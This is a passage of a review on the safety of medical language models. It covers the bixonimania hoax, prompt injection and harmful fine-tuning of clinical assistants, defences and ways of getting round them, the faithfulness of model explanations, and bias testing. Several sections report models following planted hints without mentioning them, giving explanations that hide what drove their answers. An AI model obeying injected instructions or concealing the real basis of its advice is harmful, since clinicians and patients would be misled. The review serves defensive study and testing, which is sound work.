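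### Attacks outside the laboratory

Public chatbots have already spread false text in a live demonstration. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team at the University of Gothenburg published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, an eye condition it had invented. At least one of the preprints stated that it was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* (2026), by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of these answers were to questions that asked about discoloured eyelids without naming the disease.

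*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India also cited the hoax preprints as genuine, in a paper that the medical journal *Cureus* later retracted.

Some of the chatbots probably found the pages by searching the web, since a few months is a short time for new text to pass through training into a released model. If so, the search tool would have needed to exclude preprints, or at least label them, because cleaner training data would not have prevented the error.

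Goh and colleagues (October 2026) describe these threats at length but report no attack during a patient's care. The experimental studies by Yang, Lee, Clusmann and their colleagues don't report one either. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful attack produces an answer that looks ordinary. If a hospital doesn't keep the full prompt, including retrieved documents, it will have nothing to examine after a suspicious recommendation.

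### How well the defences work

Researchers have measured only some of the defences, mostly against attackers who had not prepared for them.

| Defence | Attack | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the added weights | Harmful fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | Success fell from 100% to 72% for unnecessary X-rays, and less for other tasks |
| Rewording the input | Hidden instruction from the app | Average success fell by 33 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama 3.3 70B |
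| Rewording the input | Harmful fine-tuning | Average success fell by 43 points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama 3.3 70B |
| Rewording the input | Harmful fine-tuning that included reworded prompts | Average success fell by 10 points for GPT-4o and rose by 1 for Llama 3.3 70B |
| A reminder to act ethically | Instructions with cancer images | Success fell from 65% to 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no clear benefit for three other models |
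| A second copy of the model as supervisor | Instructions with cancer images | No clear benefit |

The harmful fine-tuning had used one fixed wording for each task, so rewording a prompt weakened the link between the question and the harmful answer. An attacker can get round this defence by training on reworded prompts as well. When Yang and colleagues did this, most of the protection disappeared. Rewording takes little effort, so a hospital could still use it to look for answers that change suspiciously, but a consistent answer would not prove that the model is free of tampering.

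The weight-shrinking result needs to be replicated. Yang and colleagues replaced each added weight x with x(1 − αe^(−x)), where α was at most 0.016. This shrinks the small values typical of such weights by less than 2%, and it is surprising that so slight a change could stop more than a quarter of the attacks on any task.

The supervisor model in Clusmann and colleagues' experiment was prompted to look for malicious content, but it received the same image as the first model and could follow the same hidden instruction. A supervisor that received only the user's request and the first model's answer would be more likely to detect an attack. It could flag an answer that recommends a product the user didn't ask about, but it couldn't detect that an answer had left out a tumour shown in the image.

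Goh and colleagues recommend further defences, including recording where data and models came from, screening inputs, limiting what a model may do, and requiring a clinician's approval. They present these as a framework that hospitals still have to test. The argument for these defences is based on how the attacks work.

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, so one defense is to keep them apart. Software can mark the discharge summary as reference material and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it, but the model may still follow them. In a stricter design, one model with no access to tools copies the woman's drugs, doses and test results into fixed fields, and the model that gives advice receives only those fields. A planted sentence praising a product would then be left out because no field exists for it. A false dose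 would still get through, and any genuine detail that the designers forgot to include a field for would be lost.

Limits on tools and permissions reduce the damage from a successful injection. If the software can open only the chart of the doctor's current patient, no instruction can make the model list every patient with HIV, because the database will reject the request. Such limits are often missing. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (2026) lists faulty permissions in retrieval systems, prompt injection and secretive vendors as areas where leaks of PHI are most common. The app's instructions also need protection and should never contain passwords or patient data. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment on ten models in which persistent questioning raised the average rate at which they revealed their instructions from 17.7% to 86.2%.

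Allowing a model to act requires more caution than allowing it only to read. In Goh and colleagues' example, a discharge assistant can draft a change to the medication list, but a clinician must approve it before the record changes. This safeguard works only if the clinician checks the draft against the chart, because the model may give a convincing reason for a harmful change.

Checking drug advice independently with conventional interaction software avoids that problem, because the software looks up drugs in a database and does not use the model's arguments. It is also more thorough than at least one older model. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison by Bischof and colleagues on real patients' medication lists, in which the standard method, based on established software, found 280 clinically relevant possible interactions and GPT-4 found 80. For one dangerous effect on heart rhythm,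 the standard method found 85 and GPT-4 found 8, or 19 when asked specifically about that effect.

That comparison did not involve an attack on GPT-4, so it does not measure how many malicious prescriptions the software would stop. The software should catch a well-known dangerous pair of drugs, like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment, if both are on the list it receives. It would not flag an unnecessary MRI scan or advice against a vaccine. It would catch thalidomide in pregnancy only if it checked for pregnancy as well as other drugs, and if the record showed that the patient was pregnant. The hospital should take the patient's details directly from the record, not from the model's summary, which the attacker may have influenced.

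A hospital can test its system by planting harmless instructions in the files of fictitious patients, such as a request to end the answer with a particular word. It should test every source of outside material, including referral letters, scanned pages, images and web searches, and run the same files without the instructions as controls. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model. If none of 100 planted instructions works, the true success rate for instructions of that kind could still be as high as 3%, and an attacker may find a wording that the testers did not try.

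## Checking whether an explanation reflects how the answer was reached

A doctor who doubts a model's advice can ask for its reasons, but the tampered models that Yang and colleagues built gave plausible reasons for harmful advice. A doctor can check such reasons against the chart or the literature. To find out whether a reason influenced the answer, a tester has to change something and run the model again.

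### Four kinds of explanation

Developers and researchers offer at least four different things as explanations of a model's answers.

| Explanation | Question it can answer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | Is there a sound medical argument for this answer? | A doctor looking for a mistake, or a patient who wants the advice in plain words |
| Cited sources | Does published evidence support this claim? | A doctor with time to read them, or a patient with help |
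| Scores for input words | Which parts of the input moved this answer? | A researcher or regulator checking whether insurance or race had an influence |
| Readings of internal activity | What information does the model hold at this point, and does it use it? | A researcher looking for the cause of a fault |

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of a single output from accounts of a model's inner workings. A doctor deciding about one patient usually wants the first kind. A regulator also needs evidence about the whole system, which no single explanation can provide.

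LIME and SHAP are two common methods for scoring input words. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It averages the change in output when a given part of the input is added, over every order in which the parts could be added.

Suppose a model gives a 20% probability of referring the woman with heart failure to a specialist when her summary omits both her kidney tests and her insurance. The probability is 30% with only the kidney tests, 70% with only the insurance and 90% with both. Adding the kidney tests raises it by 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their score is the average, 15. The insurance adds 50 or 60 points, so its score is 55. The two scores add up to the 70-point rise. A summary with 20 parts has over a million possible combinations,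 so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them.

These scores would show that insurance influenced the output, but not what the model has learned about it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues make this criticism of both methods in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026). The scores are also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a risk forecast, because a paragraph of advice has no single number to divide up, and the model may write a different paragraph next time.

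### Why a plausible reason may not be the real one

A model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text, by producing likely tokens. Medical writing often links stable kidney tests to conservative treatment, so a model can easily give that reason whether or not the tests affected its answer. Reasoning generated before the answer can influence it, because the model uses its earlier text to produce each new token, but reasoning generated afterward cannot.

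Expert review of a model's reasoning does not establish whether the model reached its answer that way. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations, because a checklist can verify what a model wrote but not why it wrote it. Some proposed tests of faithfulness have the same weakness. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, suggest checking whether a model's explanation for choosing a blood pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. That would test whether the explanation is medically correct, but a model would also pass if it chose the drug because of a brand name in the prompt and then recited the guideline.

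### Planting a cue

One way to test faithfulness is to add a cue that should not decide the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a tester asks 200 questions with and without a note that a senior colleague favours option B. The note changes 60 answers to B, and the reasoning mentions the note in 15 of those 60 cases, or 25%. Dividing 15 by all 200 questions would give 7.5%, which understates the rate because the note had no visible effect on the other 140 answers.

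Some answers would have changed anyway. If six switch to B when the tester repeats the questions without the note, the note probably caused only about 54 of the 60 changes, and the rate could be as high as 28%.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 100 MedQA questions, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it.

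| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The 51% is a share of all questions with a wrong hint, so the rate among answers the hint changed may differ. Mentioning the hint did not protect Claude from following it. A program searched for explicit references to the hint and could have missed subtle ones.

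How often the models followed the hint shows little about their medical judgement, since a user who says which answer is correct might have the answer key. Failing to acknowledge the hint is more worrying, because a doctor reading GPT-5's explanation would see medical arguments for a wrong answer and no sign that the hint had prompted it.

There is some dispute about how much an omission proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists a reply whose title states that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This could happen if the hint led the model to consider option B more closely and the written argument for B then decided the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete, but it would still have affected the answer. Planting a hint is therefore better for detecting hidden influences than for measuring whether the stated reasons matter.

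The test also needs a cue that changes the models' answers. Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, but the models then wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. This left very few cases for checking whether the explanations acknowledged the cue.

### Deleting or changing a stated reason

A tester can check a stated reason by removing it from the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues had the same three models give up to five reasons per question, each with a quotation from the question. They then blanked out the quoted words, one reason at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

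The other 90% of the reasons were not necessarily false. One exam question describes a baby with silver hair, pale skin, repeated infections and unusual white blood cells, all of which point to Chediak–Higashi syndrome. A model could use all four findings and still reach the diagnosis if any one were deleted. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one finding at a time gives only a lower bound on how many reasons matter. Deleting the findings in pairs, or all together, would be more informative.

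Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points after the deletions. They also report that deletions more often improved answers than harmed them, but that comparison is misleading because they calculated the rate of improvement only from questions the model had first got wrong (8 of the 100 for GPT-5) and the rate of harm only from those it had got right.

A better test compares how much each fact affects the answer with how often the explanations mention it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical question on which the two differed widely. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, compared with 0.10 for the next most influential fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor relying on the explanations would have checked the wrong fact. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned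 mental state 10% of the time, although it was among the strongest influences on that model's answers too.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, with 14 models and about 364,000 responses. In one part, they changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age, the presence of a symptom, or the severity of a condition. In 72.9% of responses from the 11 open models, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer didn't change. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about the chronic form, Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning was still about the acute form.

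The 72.9% figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them. In those cases, a short explanation could reasonably leave out a detail that did not require a different answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take account of a detail without restating it.

They therefore ran two more tests. They cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced key words, then had the model continue to an answer. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. Asking nine of the open models to reason step by step also gave no general gain over asking for the answer directly.

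However, accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompting changed 1,262 of 4,183 answers by MedGemma, Google's open medical model, from right to wrong or wrong to right. It made 750 correct answers wrong and 512 wrong answers correct, a net loss of 5.7 percentage points in accuracy. Written reasoning can evidently affect an answer without improving it. In one case, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and its antidote, atropine, then kept reasoning and chose a drug that would make the poisoning worse.

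Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. They call it "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did drive the answer, and they claim to have shown only decorative reasoning. Most of their open models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they had no reasoning text from the three commercial models, so their main figure may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Training a model to reason at length did not reliably help. The rate was 51% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1.

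### Checking citations against claims

A doctor can check a citation without knowing anything about the model. *When fluency outpaces provenance* divides the check into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this patient and decision. Adequacy depends on the source's date, study design and the patients it covers.

Some tools still invent or misrepresent their sources. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chat tool except OpenEvidence returned invented citations. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that a third of GPT-5's references on an orthopaedic exam were fabricated or misrepresented, and that this happened with both correct and wrong answers.

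SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web sources support the medical answers that cite them. At least half of the responses were not fully supported, according to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A model that searches the web can still cite a real page that does not contain the claim.

That figure counts whole responses, and a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If a response has ten statements, each with an independent 93% chance of being supported, only 48% of responses will be fully supported. A doctor who relies on one sentence needs the rate per statement, while a hospital that sends whole answers to patients needs the rate per response.

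Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, closer to what a busy doctor could do. They gave 14 models sections from four heart and diabetes guidelines and 222 questions answerable from them. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked that the quotation was real, and a language model judged whether it supported every detail of the sentence. The table shows six of the models.

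| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims and at least partly supported 97.7%, so claims without full support were not necessarily wrong. For example, a claim might recommend a statin and a repeat blood test in three months, while its quotation covers only the statin. The last column shows that the missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had been given. A hospital could therefore add a second program that looks for a fuller quotation before the doctor sees the answer. *Improving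 Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes a related method that checks each fact in an answer separately against retrieved sources.

Even a perfect quotation does not show how the model reached its answer. The model may have answered from memory and then found a passage that agreed. A tester could change "three months" to "six months" in the retrieved guideline. If the answer is still three months, the model probably did not use the passage. Whether it did may not matter to a doctor who only needs to know if the advice is sound. It matters more when a guideline changes, because a model that answers from memory may repeat the old advice.

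### Reading a model's internal activity

At each step, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers. According to *Glyph* (2026), which applies this kind of analysis to clinical images, reports and laboratory data, a single number in the list typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts, so nobody can read it directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list in terms of more readable features. For a list x, it computes

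z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

where z has one entry per feature, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x, by lowering ‖x − x̂‖². An older version, which *Position* (2025) describes, has no fixed K and instead adds a penalty for large entries in z.

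*Glyph* uses 8,192 features. If K were 32, the network could use only 32 of them (0.4%) to describe each patient, which makes each feature more likely to have one distinct meaning. A researcher then looks at the patients who activate a feature most strongly and labels it, for example, as "kidney failure".

The feature's label is a guess until someone tests it. To do this, the researcher sets the feature to zero, puts the edited activity back into the model and lets the model continue running. If the label is right and the model uses the feature, the predicted risk of dialysis should fall while the predicted risk of a broken hip hardly changes. The researcher should also switch off randomly chosen features for comparison, because almost any disturbance will change the output somewhat.

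The reconstruction itself causes a disturbance, since x̂ never equals x exactly. One solution is to add only the difference made by the edit:

x_new = x + (x̂_edited − x̂)

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, report that their "delta-mode" intervention cut this noise by a factor of 86. They studied FlatASCEND, an EHR foundation model with 14.5 million parameters, using outpatient data and intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV. In its earliest layer, 45.7% of the features responded to a single kind of token, such as one drug or test. By layer 6, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 kinds of token from several clinical categories. The model seems to combine individual codes into broader patterns as it processes a record.

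The evidence that the model uses these features is weaker. Altering them had a larger effect than altering random ones in three of four conditions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 21% of the features reappeared when Sainsbury and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, and they advise treating individual features as illustrations. A hospital could not base an audit on a kidney failure feature that might not reappear after retraining.

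Unstable features are less of a problem in research, where a feature can suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test on new patients. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to protein models. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) cites work by Mishra that found features with causal effects in general time-series models. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses the features during training to make a model rely less on meaningless documentation habits. For now, a doctor cannot use a reading of a model's features to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

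### Whether high-stakes decisions need an explanation

Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can follow directly. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. A readmission score that adds points for age, past admissions and kidney function needs no separate explanation, because the doctor can check the sum. Concept bottleneck models extend the idea to more complex data. They first estimate concepts that doctors recognise, such as fluid on the lungs, then base the prediction on them. A doctor can correct a wrong concept and get a new prediction.

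This argument is strong for narrow forecasts, especially if the simple model performs about as well as the complex one on the hospital's own patients. But a points score cannot draft a discharge summary, and a concept bottleneck may still use an opaque network to detect fluid on the lungs. Mesinovic and colleagues suggest that language models could avoid the trade-off between performance and explanation by laying out their reasoning as a tree or graph. The model would still have written the text in that tree or graph, so it would need the same tests as any other written reasoning.

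Others think tested performance matters more than explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify individual decisions, and that thorough validation protects patients better. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, because trials show they work. The experiments on hints and deleted reasons support this view, since they give doctors little ground for trusting an answer just because its reasoning reads well.

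A drug trial, though, tests the same molecule that patients will later take, while a vendor can update a model every few months and users can ask it anything. Validation also has to look for the right faults. The intervention in *Walk the Talk?* revealed that a patient's mental state was driving Claude's answers without Claude mentioning it, which an accuracy score would not have shown. Someone who distrusts all explanations can still use this method, because it only compares inputs with outputs.

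The EU's AI Act is compatible with both views. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, explain that the Act requires high-risk systems to come with enough information for users to interpret the outputs, understand the limits and exercise oversight. It does not prescribe SHAP or any other method. But good performance alone may not be enough. Mesinovic and colleagues report that AI tools for diabetic eye disease have faced challenges because clinicians could not explain the tools' decisions.

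Providing sources that doctors can check may be a compromise. This doesn't depend on the model describing its own reasoning correctly, and it suits the way many doctors already work. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, US and Dutch physicians described checking a model's references before relying on its output.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works with a retrieval system for dermatology. Physicians judged that 60.6% of the individual sources supported the system's answer. Across 192 questions that three physicians each rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Support is therefore a useful signal, but the percentages also imply that most of the physicians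 found a supporting source for 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Physicians who saw a supporting source for a wrong answer often gave up a correct answer of their own.

Of the three positions, relying on sources is the most practical for questions a guideline can answer, provided the system shows the exact passage beside each claim and someone tests how often the passages fail to support the claims. Mesinovic and colleagues would require clinical decision support to give both a stepwise rationale and a cross-reference to guidelines, but the evidence so far supports the cross-reference much better than the rationale. Sources help less when no guideline covers the patient's combination of illnesses, or when the reader is a patient who lacks access to the journal or the training to judge it.

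## Measuring differences between demographic groups

A hospital can check a model for unequal treatment in two ways, which measure different things. It can change only the patient's group in a case and see whether the model's answer changes, or it can run the model on real records and compare how often it is right for each group. Researchers call a failure on either test bias. For example, *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as systematic differences between subgroups in a model's performance or outputs.

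A model can give the same answer when a patient's stated race is changed and still make more errors for one racial group than another. Suppose a model detects skin infections only by searching for the word "redness" in the notes. Changing "white" to "Black" never alters its answer. But redness is harder to see on dark skin, so clinicians record it less often, and the model misses more infections in Black patients.

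A patient's race can also affect a model's answers when accuracy is equal across groups. Suppose a model is right for 90% of Black patients and 90% of white patients. Some of its errors for Black patients occur because it underestimates their pain because of their race, while its errors for white patients have other causes. Changing the patients' stated race would then change some of the answers.

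### Changing only the patient's group

In a counterfactual vignette, the tester keeps the clinical facts fixed and changes one attribute. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to an emergency case, such as one stating that the patient is uninsured, and compares the result with that for the same case without the phrase. This comparison mixes the effect of being uninsured with any effect of mentioning insurance at all. Comparing "uninsured" with "privately insured" avoids this because both versions mention insurance.

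Testers can state a patient's race or imply it through a name. Using names may reveal bias that a model has learned to avoid when race is explicit, but individual names can have their own effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B rated white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's when only names identified the patients. Nearly all of the difference came from the name Greg Baker. On a 10-point scale, the model rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the study had used only one name per group, this effect could have looked like a racial difference.

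Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 cases in two versions, one with a white patient and one with a Black patient, and asks whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In 120 cases the model refers only the white patient, and in 20 it refers only the Black patient. The answer differs in 140 pairs (14%), and the net gap in referral rates is (120 − 20)/1,000, or 10 percentage points.

The tester also needs to know how often the answer changes when the case stays the same, as in tests of wording. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases repeatedly through six models. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and the other models' rates ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The rate also depended on the decision. For the main model, it was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled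 drugs, which the prompt did not define.

| 1,000 pairs | Referred only in first version | Referred only in second version | Changed | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patient, then Black patient | 120 | 20 | 14% | 10 points |
| Identical case, run twice | about 44 | about 43 | 8.7% | about 0 |

Subtracting 8.7% from 14% would understate the effect of race. If the model refers a patient with probability p in one version and q in the other, the expected share of changed pairs is

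average change rate on repetition + (p − q)²

If being Black lowers a patient's chance of referral by 10 percentage points in every case, the second term is 0.01. The share of changed pairs then rises by only one percentage point, even though 100 fewer patients per 1,000 get a referral. A model that changes 13% of its answers on repetition could therefore produce the result in the example, and a tester who compared only 14% with 13% would probably dismiss the difference.

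The direction of the changes is more informative. If race had no effect, the 140 changed pairs would split about evenly, and a split of 120 to 20 is more than eight standard deviations from even. McNemar's test is the standard way to check for such an imbalance. The 95% confidence interval for the net gap is about 8 to 12 points. But if the model favours white patients with chest pain and Black patients with headaches, the two effects may cancel out in the net gap, so the tester should also examine each kind of case separately.

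Repeating the identical case does not control for the effect of changing words, so Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases as a second control in *Compared to What?*. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to 919 MedQA questions, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. When they reanalysed an earlier dataset in which patients' gender and writing style had seemed to affect treatment advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method did find a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it can detect bias. MedGuard's race equity score uses neither repeated cases nor paraphrases as a control.

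### What relabelled cases have shown

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest tests of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each once without a label and once with each of 31 sociodemographic labels, and collected over 1.7 million answers. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, far more often for high-income patients than for lower-income ones.

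The largest effect was on mental health assessments. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended them about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, but the abstract of the study itself compares the rate with what was clinically indicated. That comparison doesn't by itself show a difference between groups, because a model could recommend too many assessments for everyone.

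Extra care can harm patients, since an unnecessary procedure can injure them and a needless mental health referral may distract a doctor from a physical illness. Random variation is unlikely to explain these results, because it would not consistently favour the same groups over so many cases.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that 15 of the 16 that looked for gender bias reported it, as did 10 of the 11 that looked for racial or ethnic bias. These counts don't measure how large the differences were. They may also be too high, since journals tend to favour positive findings and few studies measured how often a model's answers change when the same question is repeated.

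Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The children differed only in sex, race, family income or where they lived. When both had the same risk factor, such as a poor diet, the chatbots chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons, the Hispanic child over the white child in 33 of 42, and the Black child over the white child in 29 of 42. ChatGPT rated the Black and white children equal every time. The chatbots' answers differed on whether urban or rural children were at greater risk.

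These answers have some basis, because obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States. But the prompts stated that all other conditions were equal, and much of the difference in obesity rates comes from conditions such as income, food and neighbourhood. The experiment cannot show whether the models were using national statistics or treating race itself as a cause. The study's "decision change rates", such as 52.4% for urban and rural children, measure how often a model's choice changed when both children were given a risk factor, not how often group membership changed an answer.

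In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for associations that the models do not state openly. Each model assigned words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups. The score is the share of favourable words assigned to the socially favoured group, plus the share of unfavourable words assigned to the other group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete one. For example, a model that assigns 80% of the favourable words to white patients and 70% of the unfavourable words to Black patients scores 0.5.

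The average score was 0.38, and the highest averages were for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). The models had to assign every word to a group, so a model that consistently applied a slight preference could get an extreme score. ChatGPT-4o's score of 0.997 on patients' race therefore does not mean that it would treat nearly every Black patient worse.

The models also made comparative decisions. For example, they wrote profiles of a white and a Black patient and then chose which one was more likely to follow medical advice. About 66% of the choices matched the stereotype. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (every choice is stereotyped), decisions about socioeconomic status scored only 0.12, even though the word associations for this category were strong. Religion had weak word associations (0.18) but the most biased decisions (0.40).

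The abstract states that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios show the opposite. For race, the ratio was 0.166, so each one-point rise in the association score was associated with a drop in the odds of a stereotyped choice to about a sixth. Jia and colleagues suggest that strong associations trigger the models' safety training. A reverse-coded scale would produce the same pattern. Until someone resolves this, a hospital should not substitute the word test for testing clinical decisions.

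### Null and mixed results

Young and Matthews found no clear racial or sex bias in the 17 models they tested in November 2026. They used six pain cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a published set written by a clinician, and presented each case with eight combinations of race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the Q-Pain cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of white men by more than 0.17 points out of 10. A less strict correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients.

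The opioid results were less precise. For 9 of 238 Q-Pain comparisons, the data could not rule out a difference of 10 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. Many of the decisions may also have been too easy to reveal a small bias, since 9 of the 17 model configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. Differences between models were much larger than differences between demographic groups. The smallest model recommended the high dose for white men in 93% of responses, compared with 6% for Gemma 3 12B.

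A pilot version of the experiment had little chance of detecting bias because the cases included the patient's own pain rating, which two of the four models copied every time. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before the main tests.

With enough data, a statistical test can also detect differences too small to matter much. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports on 25,380 assessments of 705 dental X-rays by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding race or sex labels produced statistically significant changes in all three models' assessments, and Claude gave Black patients a worse prognosis than white patients. But the largest effect on any graded outcome, such as prognosis, was less than 6% of the distance between neighbouring grades.

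The null result for pain does not refute Omar and colleagues' findings, because the tasks, models and labels differed. Young and Matthews also cite a triage study that checked changes in priority against patients' outcomes. It found harmful changes linked to homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use, but not to race, language or insurance. A hospital that tested only race and sex would miss these harmful changes.

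### Comparing accuracy on real records

To compare accuracy between groups, a tester needs real records and a reliable answer for each patient, such as a biopsy result. The tester runs the model on every eligible patient from a given period and measures its missed cases and false alarms separately for each group. Small groups make the result uncertain. The 20-point accuracy gap described earlier, between 900 majority and 100 minority patients, has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 20 minority patients, the margin would be about 20 points.

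In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on hospital notes from MIMIC-III and tested it on more than 50 prediction tasks. Performance often differed significantly between groups defined by sex, language, ethnicity or insurance, usually in favour of the majority group. By contrast, Dadsetan and colleagues found little difference between groups in their diagnosis-coding experiment before they added privacy protection.

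Gaps also occur in medical imaging. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) tested chest X-ray models on large US datasets and found that the models wrongly reported no disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* combines the two methods by measuring the accuracy of models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases while changing the patient's race and sex. Black patients accounted for 4 of the 10 instances of significantly lower accuracy among the four racial groups, which the paper describes as disproportionate. But if every group had the same risk, a given group would have four or more of the ten instances about 22% of the time by chance. The design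 also cannot detect accuracy gaps that arise because a disease looks different, or clinicians describe it differently, in real patients from different groups.

### Accuracy across languages

A fair comparison between languages uses the same questions in each, with translations checked by bilingual clinicians. In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Correctness was 18% lower in the other languages than in English, and consistency was 29% lower.

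Those results come from models of GPT-3.5's generation, and the gap has probably narrowed for widely used languages. Leading 2025 models score highly on Japanese licensing questions, but those scores do not measure the gap because the models did not answer the same questions in English. The scores are also weak evidence about languages with much less medical text, or about patients who mix two languages in one message.

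Changing the language does not necessarily remove social bias. In a preliminary check by Jia and colleagues, the models' bias scores in Chinese correlated strongly with those in English (above 0.84).

### Accuracy across genetic ancestries

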